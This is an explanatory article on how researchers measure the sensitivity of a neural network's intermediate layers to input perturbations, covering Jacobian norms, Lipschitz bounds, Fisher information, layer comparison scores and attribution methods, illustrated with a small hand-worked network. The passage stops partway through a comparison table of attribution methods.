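# Measuring how sensitive the intermediate layers of a neural network are to its inputs

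## What it means for a layer to be sensitive to the input

A neural network computes its output from its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned in training, and passes the result on. An image classifier, for example, takes in a photograph as a list of colour values and outputs a score for each possible class, such as cat or truck. A slight change to the photograph also changes the numbers in the intermediate layers. The change may grow in one layer and shrink in the next, and some of it may never reach the output. Researchers measure these intermediate changes mostly to learn why a network fails and which part of it to fix.

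### Layers, feature maps and split points

A layer's activations are the list of numbers it produces for a given input, and each position in the list is a unit. Much of the research on layer sensitivity uses image networks, where many layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, and these sums form a new grid. The layer has many kernels, each with its own output channel, and the grid of activations that one channel produces for an input is a feature map. Chapter 10 of *Deep Learning with Python* instead uses "feature map" for the whole stack of grids, whose dimensions are width, height and channels. It also describes the channels as encoding relatively independent features, which is a good reason to examine them one at a time.

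Layers can be large, even in a small image classifier such as ResNet-20. Its input is typically a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The first layer turns these into 16 feature maps of 32 by 32, or 16,384 activations.

If each layer uses only the previous layer's output, a researcher can cut the network after any layer, which is then called the split point. The front part, F, contains the layers up to and including the split point, and the back part, B, contains the rest, so the output for an input x is B(F(x)). In networks with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, the cut has to fall between blocks, or the front part has to pass on the skipped values as well. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) moved the split point through a network to compare its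 layers. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) made a single cut near the end of an 18-layer classifier. Their front part reduces a picture to 512 numbers, and their back part is one linear layer that turns those numbers into ten class scores.

A layer can be written as a function F(x) of the network's input. Recorded activations give the values of F only on the inputs that were tested, but F also determines how those values would change if the input were slightly different. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) bases its comparison of networks on the fact that two layers can have well-matched activations and still respond differently to small changes in the input.

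### Perturbations, budgets and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a change η added to an input x. The clean run is the network's computation on x, and the perturbed run is its computation on x + η. Researchers keep η small by setting a budget, which is an upper limit on its size. They usually measure size with either the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length √(η1² + η2² + …), or the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single input value.

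For images, the most familiar budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value change by at most 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers. They are 8/255 for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, 4/255 for the larger ones in ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for a separate CIFAR-10 track.

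The two norms permit quite different changes. The L-infinity budget allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to move by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget allows a single colour value to shift by half its range, far more than the L-infinity budget allows. A claim that a layer is "sensitive to small changes" therefore needs to specify the norm.

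An adversarial example is an input changed within such a budget to make the network give a wrong answer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found that an attacker can compute such changes efficiently by following the gradient of a suitable objective. Szegedy's group coined the term and showed that deep image classifiers were easy to fool.

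In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) trained a ResNet-20 without a defence that classified 92.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A standard attack at 8/255 made it misclassify all of those images. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. By Bunzel's count, 98 such CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 classify an average of 53.44% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. The best of them reaches 75.28% under attack. On unaltered images it reaches 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

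### Sensitivity and influence in a two-input network

A layer's sensitivity is how much its activations change when the input changes by a given small amount. If F(x) is the layer's activations on input x, then adding a perturbation η to the input moves them by a distance ‖F(x + η) − F(x)‖, called the displacement. When η is very small, the displacement is approximately ‖Jη‖, where J is the Jacobian at x, the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every input value.

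Layer influence concerns the other side of the split point: how much a change in the layer's activations changes the network's output. A layer can have plenty of sensitivity and little influence, or the reverse, and a network small enough to work out by hand is enough to show it. It has two inputs, x1 and x2. Layer 1 has two units and computes

(3·x1, 0.5·x2).

The output is a single number, 0.1 times the first unit plus 2 times the second. Multiplied out, the output is 0.3·x1 + 1·x2.

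| Input step of length 1 | Change in layer 1 | Displacement of layer 1 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| along x1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| along x2 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| along (0.29, 0.96) | (0.86, 0.48) | 0.99 | 1.04 |

A step along x1 moves layer 1 six times as far as a step along x2, but it moves the output less than a third as much. The layer and the output are therefore most sensitive to different directions. The last row gives the step an attacker with an L2 budget would pick, since no other step of length 1 changes the output more. It moves layer 1 only a third as far as a step of that length can.

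Suppose now that the network is a classifier that assigns class A when the output is positive and class B when it is negative. The input (1, −0.4) gives an output of −0.1, so the network assigns it to class B. Raising x1 by 0.2 displaces layer 1 by 0.6 and doesn't change the class, whereas raising x2 by 0.2 displaces layer 1 by only 0.1 but changes the class to A.

Papers often blur the distinction. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a "Layer Vulnerability Score", a relative displacement that divides the displacement under attack by the size of the layer's clean activations. The paper treats a high score as a sign of "a critical vulnerability point". That inference requires an assumption about the layer's influence on the output, which the score does not measure. In the two-input network, an attacker with an L-infinity budget would raise both inputs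 by the full amount. The first unit would then account for 97% of the squared displacement but only 23% of the change in output.

Papers also use the word "sensitivity" inconsistently, so readers have to check which side of the split point it refers to. *SAfER* (2023) defines a layer's importance as how much the network's predictions change when that layer is disturbed. This is influence, but the paper calls its topic layer-wise sensitivity. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) computes a score from derivatives of the loss with respect to a layer's activations, and describes that score as both "sensitivity" and "influence".

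The size of a unit's activation does not show how much the unit influences the output either. With the input (1, 1), the first unit of the small network has an activation of 3 but contributes only 0.3 to the output, while the second has an activation of 0.5 and contributes 1. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) raised a related objection to treating activation values as importance. A ReLU, a common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero, never has a negative activation, but it can still lower a prediction.

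Large models show the same separation. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which a layer's activations at each word or word fragment form a vector with thousands of entries. They estimated how many independent directions of change in that vector have a real effect on the model's predictions. The median was between 23 and 47 directions depending on the model, or 0.7% to 1.2% of those available, and the directions differed from one context to another. However, Shafran and Geva changed the activations directly, so their figures measure only influence, not how much of the displacement from an actual change of input falls within those directions.

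### Which layer is to blame

When a network gives a wrong answer, the layer with the largest displacement or the most influence is not necessarily the cause. Coppola and Lee argue that sensitivity shows which channels change along with an attack, but not how any one of them makes the whole model fail. A large influence may also be appropriate. For example, the second unit of the small network has a large effect on the output, as it should if x2 carries most of the useful evidence.

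A more basic difficulty is that a layer's sensitivity can change without any change in the network's behaviour. If we change layer 1 of the small network so that its second unit computes 5·x2 instead of 0.5·x2, and reduce that unit's weight in the output from 2 to 0.2, the network gives the same output as before for every input and makes the same mistakes. But layer 1 is now ten times as sensitive to x2, and a given change in its second unit has a tenth of its former effect on the output. If we assigned blame for the mistakes by either number, we would shift it from one layer to the other.

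Attributing an error to a layer requires a standard for what that layer should have produced. Hu and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images, as their standard. If CLIP could still recognise the right class from the front part's 512 numbers, after a translation step, they attributed the error to the back part, which was the final layer, and otherwise to the front part. They attributed about 90% of adversarial errors to the front part, but only about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, so the same network can have different weak points for different kinds of error. The exact percentages depend on the quality of the translation and on how errors were counted when both parts were at fault. Hu and colleagues attributed these entirely to the front part, because any repair there would mean adjusting the final layer too.

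### Why researchers measure it

One purpose of measuring a layer's sensitivity is to explain errors. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated how much each layer of a handwritten-digit classifier contributed to its loss of accuracy under attack. The first layer accounted for 47 percentage points in a normally trained model and 5 in an adversarially trained one. Two of the other weak layers contained max pooling, which kept only the largest of every four activations, so the group tried average pooling, which discards less. It was more robust on both digits and small photographs.

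Others look for fragile features. In Coppola and Lee's ResNet-20, disturbing only three particular channels of the 16 in the first layer cut accuracy by 98%, while disturbing most other sets of three had only a marginal effect. An average over the whole layer would have hidden this difference. Coppola and Lee found it through activation swapping, which replaces some activations in the clean run with their counterparts from the perturbed run.

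The most practical reason to measure a layer's sensitivity is to decide where to repair a model. Before changing anything, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) ranks layers, and then single units, by how much they contribute to a fault. In the experiments of *DeepProv* (2025), repairing just one layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, which was about 85% of the improvement from repairing all layers. Early layers gave the largest gains.

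Still, the place where a measurement locates something is not necessarily the best place to intervene. The clearest evidence comes from a different kind of repair, correcting facts stored in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer helps predict how well an edit at that layer will work. Once the choice of layer was known, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report a milder mismatch in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with, but did not exactly match, the layers that tracing had picked out, and Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing the edits themselves.

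## Derivatives of a layer with respect to the input

Whether the aim is to explain an error or to choose a layer to repair, a researcher first needs a number for how strongly a layer responds to its input. Calculus supplies the most basic one. The activations of layer n are a function of the input, built by applying the layers one after another:

F(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …).

The Jacobian J of the map from the input to a layer has one row for each unit in the layer and one column for each input value. A small perturbation η of the input changes the layer's activations by approximately Jη. By the chain rule, J is a product of Jacobians, each containing the derivatives of one layer with respect to the layer before it.

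In the two-input network, layer 1 computes (3·x1, 0.5·x2), so its Jacobian has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5). That network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every input. With ReLUs or other nonlinear units, the Jacobian changes from one input to the next. For the first layer of ResNet-20, it has 16,384 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 50 million entries for a single small photograph. Because the Jacobian is so large, researchers reduce it to a few summary numbers.

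### Average and worst-case response

The Frobenius norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For layer 1 it is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, explain why the norm measures an average response. If we add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every input value, the expected squared displacement is ε times the squared Frobenius norm, because the terms that mix two different input values average out to zero. For a step of length 1 in a random direction, the typical (root-mean-square) displacement is the Frobenius norm divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. In the two-input network, this is 3.04/√2 = 2.15.

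The worst case is the largest singular value of J. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the stretch factors along them. Layer 1 stretches x1 by 3 and x2 by 0.5, so those are its singular values. The top right singular vector is the input direction with the largest stretch factor, so a step along it moves the layer furthest for its length. The top left singular vector is the direction in which that step moves the layer.

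With d input values, the largest singular value can exceed the typical random response by a factor of up to √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A layer may therefore change little under random noise but a lot under a chosen perturbation of the same size. The largest singular value gives the worst case only when the perturbation's L2 norm is limited. If the L-infinity norm is limited instead, the worst perturbation raises or lowers every input value by the full amount allowed, and a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 such combinations, far too many to check.

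Novak and colleagues used the average-case measure on whole networks. They trained thousands of fully connected image classifiers, usually keeping only those that labelled every training image correctly, and computed the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the image. Networks with smaller Jacobian norms tended to do better on new images. Training on random labels raised the norm, and data augmentation lowered it. The norm was also lower near training images than elsewhere in the input space, so measuring sensitivity on random noise images would misrepresent a network's sensitivity on real ones.

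These results concern the network's output, not its hidden layers. Part of the link with test performance may reflect confidence, since a class probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes even when the layers below do. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities, predicted test performance less well.

### Estimating the norms without building the matrix

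Neither norm requires the full matrix. The software that computes gradients during training can also compute Jv, a Jacobian-vector product, for any input direction v. It carries v forward through the network alongside x and multiplies it by each layer's derivative in turn. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. A backward pass gives uᵀJ, the gradient of the sum of the layer's activations weighted by u.

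The Frobenius norm can be estimated by averaging ‖Jv‖² over random vectors v with independent standard normal entries and taking the square root. The usual method for the largest singular value is power iteration, which starts with any v, computes Jv, multiplies the result by Jᵀ with a backward pass, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. In the two-input network, if v starts with equal parts x1 and x2, their ratio is 36 to 1 after one round and 1,296 to 1 after two. The direction of v soon settles on x1, and ‖Jv‖ approaches 3. The direction takes much longer to settle when the top two singular values are nearly equal. Stopping early gives an underestimate, because the largest singular value is the maximum of ‖Jv‖ over all v of length 1.

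The savings matter most in language models, whose input is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), each represented by a long vector called an embedding. With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the Jacobian of one layer with respect to the whole input would have about 17 trillion entries. *Chaos in reason* (2026) avoids storing such a matrix by computing exact Jacobians for one component of a layer at a time. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) needed only one direction u in the model's final hidden layer, so a single backward pass gave them uᵀJ for every input token. The full Jacobian would have taken one pass per dimension of that layer.

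### Why per-layer bounds overshoot

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) bounds how much each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies the bounds. This takes less computation than differentiating the whole map from the input to the layer. A fully connected or convolutional layer with ReLUs computes max(0, Wx + b). The bias b cancels when we subtract the clean run from the perturbed run, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most the largest singular value of W. Max pooling does not increase distances either. The product of the bounds is an upper bound on how much the network can stretch any perturbation, large or small.

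In the two-input network, the bound is nearly six times too high. The second layer's weight vector, (0.1, 2), has length 2.00, so the product of the two layers' largest singular values is 3 × 2.00 = 6.0. But the derivative of the output with respect to the input is (0.3, 1), which has length 1.04. The first layer stretches x1 the most, and the second layer gives the resulting unit a weight of only 0.1. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction to which the next layer responds most, and here the two are almost perpendicular.

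For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, Szegedy's group reported bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. Their product, ignoring the network's normalisation layers, is about 793,000. If the correct class scores 10 points higher than the runner-up, this bound rules out a change of class only for perturbations shorter than about 0.00001, which is far less than one step in a single colour value. The group correctly cautioned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds guarantee that none do.

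*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two reasons for the gap between such bounds and measured responses in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. First, as in the small example, the previous layer may be unable to produce the direction that a layer stretches most. Second, ReLUs and max pooling usually shrink distances, while the bound assumes only that they don't enlarge them.

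The mismatch also occurs in large language models. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. It compared the 64 directions in which one layer's output changes most with the 64 directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap was at or near 0.016, the value expected for randomly chosen directions.

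The individual factors are also unreliable for ranking layers, because the rescaling that left the two-input network's output unchanged also works between ReLU layers. It can multiply one layer's bound by ten and divide the next layer's by ten, so AlexNet's bound of 11 for the fifth convolutional layer is not evidence that this layer is the weak one.

Bounds can be tighter if they only have to hold near a given input. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) identified the units that stay at zero for every perturbation up to a given size. These units don't contribute to the change in the layer's output, and excluding them gave tighter bounds for networks as large as AlexNet and VGG-16. In the experiments in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020), the local bound was far below the simple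 one for small perturbations but approached it for large ones, because a large enough perturbation can activate almost any unit.

### The pullback metric and Fisher information

The matrix M = JᵀJ shows how the layer's sensitivity depends on the direction of the input change, which a single norm leaves out. For a small input step v, the squared displacement of the layer is approximately vᵀMv. For layer 1, M is diagonal with entries 9 and 0.25. Geometers call M the pullback metric because it expresses distances in the layer in terms of the input.

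M has one row and one column per input value, however many units the layer has, so we can use it to compare layers of different widths. It also stays the same if we reorder the units, rotate the activations or add a constant to them. Reordering or rotating would change the individual entries of J, even though the layer would still distinguish the same inputs equally well.

The link to statistics comes from asking how well an observer could tell x from x + η by looking at noisy activations. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the squared discriminability is

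d′² = ηᵀJᵀΣ⁻¹Jη.

The matrix JᵀΣ⁻¹J is the Fisher information about the input. When every unit has independent noise of the same variance, it equals the pullback metric divided by that variance.

The assumed noise can change which input change is easier to detect. If both units of layer 1 have noise with a standard deviation of 1, raising x1 by 0.2 gives d′ = 0.6, and an ideal observer choosing between the original and changed inputs is right 62% of the time. Raising x2 by 0.2 gives d′ = 0.1 and 52%. But if the second unit's noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the change in x2 gives d′ = 1 and 69%, more than the change in x1. Most artificial networks have no such noise when they run, so researchers have to assume a Σ. Using the plain pullback metric amounts to assuming equal noise everywhere.

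The assumption is unnecessary at the end of a language model, because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Liu and colleagues derived the Fisher matrix of that distribution with respect to the final hidden layer and pulled it back to each token's embedding. The resulting matrix weights the layer's displacement by its effect on the prediction, so it combines the layer's sensitivity to the input with its influence on the output. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is proportional to how much the distribution changes on average under small random perturbations of that token's embedding.

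The pullback metric M can also be split into its trace and its shape. The trace equals the squared Frobenius norm of J and gives the total gain. The shape is M divided by its trace, and it shows how the sensitivity is spread over input directions. For layer 1, the trace is 9.25, of which 97% comes from x1 and 3% from x2.

### Comparing layers by their sensitivity

M describes a layer at only one input. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani extended this description to a whole dataset. They choose a family of k perpendicular input directions, written as the columns of a matrix P, and average (JP)ᵀ(JP) over all inputs to get a k-by-k matrix G. This requires only k Jacobian-vector products per input. They proved that, under equal noise, G determines the expected discriminability for every distribution of small perturbations within the family, and that two layers with different G must differ in expected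 discriminability for at least one such distribution.

To compare two layers, they calculate the Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score, or S-RAS. After adding a small constant to the diagonals of both matrices, G₁ and G₂, so that neither contains a zero sensitivity, they compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₖ of G₁⁻¹G₂. These are ratios of squared sensitivity along k directions. The score is

S-RAS = exp(−√((ln²λ₁ + … + ln²λₖ)/k)).

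Identical matrices have ratios of 1 and a score of 1. Layer 1 of the small network and its rescaled version, which computes (3·x1, 5·x2), have ratios of 1 and 100 and a score of about 0.04. The two networks still have identical outputs if the rescaled one has a smaller output weight. A low S-RAS therefore shows that the layers respond differently, even though the networks may behave the same.

A high score can guarantee only loose agreement between the two layers' discriminabilities when there are many directions. With k directions, a score of S ensures that they agree to within a factor of S to the power −√k, which is about 19 for k = 768 and S = 0.9.

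As a first check, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained ten copies of a small CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting points. They then tested whether a layer in one copy was more similar to the same layer in another copy than to the other seven candidates. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. They tried both random directions and principal directions, along which the images in the dataset vary most.

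| Measure | Random directions | Principal directions |
|---|---|---|
| S-RAS, 16 directions | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| S-RAS, 768 directions | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| S-RAS on shape only, 768 directions | 55.7% | 78.1% |
| Metrics compared image by image, 256 directions | 45.6% | 46.3% |

The standard alternative, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), scored 94.4%. CKA measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both layers. It needs only ordinary runs of the network and no derivatives, so it takes less compute and is slightly better at finding matching layers. The drop in the shape-only row shows that much of what identifies a layer in these networks is its total gain, which differs with depth. Comparing the metrics image by image worked well with 16 directions, at 73.8% and 83.2%, but got worse as the number of directions grew.

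Derivatives avoid a known weakness of CKA. Adding a constant to the activations for one subset of the inputs can change a CKA score considerably, even though the layer's response to small changes around each input stays the same. Such a shift does not change G.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also compared standard training with adversarial training. They used ResNet-18 classifiers trained with either the ordinary objective or one of three adversarial ones (PGD, TRADES and MART). The perturbation family consisted of 32 smooth warps of the image. For each class, they subtracted one group's average G from the other's, measured at the layer just before the class scores. The eigenvectors of the difference gave warps to which one group was more sensitive than the other.

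They then applied these warps to test images and ran the images through models that had not been used to choose the warps. For each model, they recorded how much further the correct class's lead fell under the warps that favoured one group than under those that favoured the other. The difference between the groups was 0.99 for standard against PGD, 1.22 for standard against TRADES and 1.14 for standard against MART. In all three comparisons, the chosen warps produced a larger difference than random warps, warps to which both groups were sensitive, and warps derived after shuffling the group labels. The differences were smaller between PGD and TRADES (0.28), TRADES and MART (0.22), and PGD and MART (−0.01).

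Adversarial training had therefore changed which small deformations the networks respond to, and a difference in derivatives at one layer predicted effects of finite size on unseen images. The test measures a contrast between directions, so it does not show that the adversarially trained layers are less sensitive overall. The warps also differ from the pixel-level perturbations that adversarial training is meant to resist. Several simpler measures, including CKA, could already distinguish the standard models from the robust ones when applied directly to the layers, but the derivatives also provide a set of images that show where the groups differ.

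The noise term can be properly tested on recordings from living brains, because researchers can measure the noise in neurons. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani analysed responses to striped patterns in the visual cortex of mice. They tried to identify which of six brain areas a recording came from by finding the closest match in a different animal. The Fisher version succeeded in 45.8% of cases, CKA in 28.8%, and the version without noise in 22.2%. CKA was slightly better at identifying the depth of a recording within one area, succeeding in 48.3% of cases compared with 46.6% for the Fisher version.

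### Measurements in language models

Input-to-layer Jacobians are harder to compute and interpret for language models, and measurements on large ones are recent. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computed, for each layer, a matrix that maps the input embeddings to that layer's activations, in models including Llama 3.2 3B. He found that these matrices act along fewer and fewer directions with depth. They are "detached" Jacobians, which treat certain nonlinear factors as constants at their current values so that multiplying the matrix by the input reproduces the layer's activations almost exactly, which the ordinary Jacobian doesn't do.

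The difference matters for sensitivity. The common Swish unit, for example, computes z·s(z), where s is the logistic function. At z = −1, s is 0.27 and the output is −0.27. Freezing s gives a slope of 0.27, which reproduces the output exactly when multiplied by z, but the unit's true derivative there is only 0.07. Golden's matrices describe how a layer produced its activations, so their low dimensionality is at best indirect evidence of how the layer responds to a change in its input.

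Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the ordinary Jacobians of all layers together and calculated the effective rank of the product, a count of directions weighted by how much each contributes to the squared response. The effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, it was about 326 before training and about 42 after. The response was therefore already concentrated before training, and training made it much more so.

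Directions that contribute little to the effective rank can still affect the output, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe only about seven directions as surviving. In the small network, layer 1 has an effective rank of 1.13 out of 2, and x2, the direction that barely counts towards that rank, changes the output most. Fernando and Guitchounts also simplified the models' task by passing the last token of each text through the layers as if it stood alone, which leaves out every effect that one word has on the processing of another.

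Another problem is that averaging derivatives over many inputs can hide sensitivity, because positive and negative values cancel. If a unit's derivative is 2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half, the mean is 0, although the unit is sensitive on all of them. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed a tool that Anthropic had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens averages the derivatives of the final layer with respect to a hidden layer over many texts and token positions. It therefore measures the hidden layer's influence rather than its sensitivity, but averaging can cause cancellation in both. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the average Jacobian were quite different from those of the individual Jacobians. A direction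 remains in the average only if the response to it is consistent across contexts and token positions. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani avoided the cancellation by averaging JᵀJ, which would be 4 for every input in the example above.

### Where derivatives fail

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so it can mispredict the effect of a larger one. If layer 1 had a third ReLU unit that computed max(0, x1 − 1), the unit's derivative at x1 = 0.9 would be zero, but raising x1 by 0.2 would switch it on and raise its output to 0.1. At x1 = 1 the derivative does not exist, so software substitutes a conventional value. Between such kinks a ReLU network is linear, so the Jacobian predicts changes exactly until a unit switches on or off. Novak and colleagues counted these switches along paths through the input space and found fewer near training images, which suggests that the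 linear description holds over longer distances there.

The derivative can also understate the effect of a large input change when a unit is saturated, even if its activation function is smooth. A logistic unit whose input is 10 has an activation of 0.99995 and a derivative of 0.000045. Lowering its input by 10 reduces the activation to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large as the derivative predicts. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, reduces this problem by averaging derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

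Even with smooth, unsaturated units, a perturbation can be too large for a linear approximation. Whether 8/255 is small enough depends on the network, the layer and the image. One can check this with little compute by running the network on x + η and comparing the layer's actual displacement with the prediction Jη.

A very small step can make the measurement unreliable when the researcher measures the displacement by running the network twice, because computers round every intermediate result and a deep network can amplify the rounding errors. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that some extremely small perturbations of a language model's input left the output identical down to the last bit, while others produced changes that were mostly amplified rounding error. In that range, the measured response depended on the size of the step and not on the Jacobian's singular values,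 which varied by five orders of magnitude. Only larger perturbations produced a signal above the noise.

In a text model, the derivative with respect to a token's embedding describes what would happen if the embedding moved slightly, but a user can only replace one token with another. The possible inputs are isolated points, and the distance between them may be far too long for a linear approximation, whatever step size is used to estimate the derivative. Golden makes this point about his own matrices, which he expects to be very different even a short distance from the input where he computed them. A large derivative at the word "bridge" shows that the layer is sensitive to small changes in that embedding, but finding out what the layer does when the word is "tunnel" requires running the model again.

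## Tracing a hidden unit's response to parts of the input

Once researchers have used a measurement to single out a hidden unit, such as one in a channel that an attack disturbs unusually strongly, they will want to know which pixels or words the unit responds to. An attribution divides the unit's response among the parts of the input. Researchers designed most attribution methods to explain a network's final output, but the same formulas work for a hidden unit because its activation h is also a single number computed from the input.

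The methods can disagree even about one unit with two inputs. Consider a unit that computes

h = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 2).

At the input (1, 1), its activation is 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum inside the ReLU is −0.5, so the activation is 0.

### The gradient, and gradient times input

The gradient of the unit's activation h is the unit's row of the layer's Jacobian. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass. At (1, 1) the gradient is (2, 1), so the activation rises twice as fast with x1 as with x2. These slopes don't depend on how much of either input is present.

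Gradient times input accounts for each input's value by multiplying it by the corresponding derivative, xᵢ·∂h/∂xᵢ, which takes negligible extra computation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point because people who debug linear models routinely multiply coefficients by feature values. At (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 1. They add up to 3, although the activation is only 1, because the method doesn't assign the constant −2 to either input.

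At (0.5, 0.5), the gradient and both products are zero, even though raising x1 by 0.5 would increase the unit's activation from 0 to 0.5.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal. For images this is usually a black picture, and for text a list of zero embeddings. The score of input i is

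IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂xᵢ dα,

where the derivative is the one at the point x′ + α(x − x′). In practice, one picks m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x, runs a backward pass from the unit at each point, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by x − x′.

For the small unit and a baseline of (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α), and the unit stays off until α reaches 2/3. The average gradient is therefore a third of (2, 1), which gives scores of 0.67 and 0.33. They add up to 1, the difference between the activation at the input and at the baseline. Users can check their arithmetic against this property, called completeness. With 10 steps, the scores for the small unit are 0.8 and 0.4, so their total is 20% too high. With 20 steps, it is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5% with 20 to 300 steps, but used 100 to 1,000 for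 a highly nonlinear translation network.

At (0.5, 0.5), integrated gradients from (0, 0) also gives zero to both inputs, because the unit never switches on along the path. The scores only account for activation the unit already has, so they don't show how easily it could switch on. A different baseline can help: starting from (1, 1), the scores at (0.5, 0.5) are −0.67 and −0.33, which divide the drop in activation between the two inputs. Someone studying an attack can likewise use the clean image as the baseline and the attacked image as the input, so that the scores divide the unit's change in activation among the altered pixels.

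The straight line is one of many possible paths. If x1 rises from 0 to 1 before x2 does, the unit is on only while x2 is rising, so x2 gets the whole activation. The reverse order gives it all to x1. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, averages over all such orders and gives each input 0.5. With n inputs there are n! orders, so for networks with many inputs the average has to be estimated from a sample of orders. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the straight line and this average is somewhat subjective.

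They argued that only methods based on such paths satisfy a short list of desirable properties, including completeness, and that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a gap in the first claim. The theorem behind it comes from cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall when an input rises. Adding a condition repaired the result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of properties, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. No proof can settle whether an explanation of a hidden unit should have those properties.

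### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces part of the input with a neutral value and records how far the unit's activation falls:

score of part S = h(x) − h(x with S replaced).

Occlusion uses no derivatives, so kinks and flat stretches don't mislead it the way they can mislead gradient methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) notes that covering patches works better than covering single pixels, because an object with one pixel missing is still easy to identify.

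This method needs one extra run of the network for each part of the input. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph needs 196 runs if it is divided into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and 50,176 if each pixel is tested separately. But every run yields the activations of all the units, so the same 196 runs produce a map for each unit, whereas gradient methods need new backward passes for every unit.

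Occlusion scores can be misleading when inputs act together. At (1, 1), setting either input of the small unit to zero reduces its activation from 1 to 0, so both inputs score 1 and the total is twice the activation. For a unit that computes max(x1, x2), setting either input to zero at (1, 1) leaves the activation unchanged, so both inputs score 0.

| Method, at (1, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum | Cost for one unit |
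|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 backward pass |
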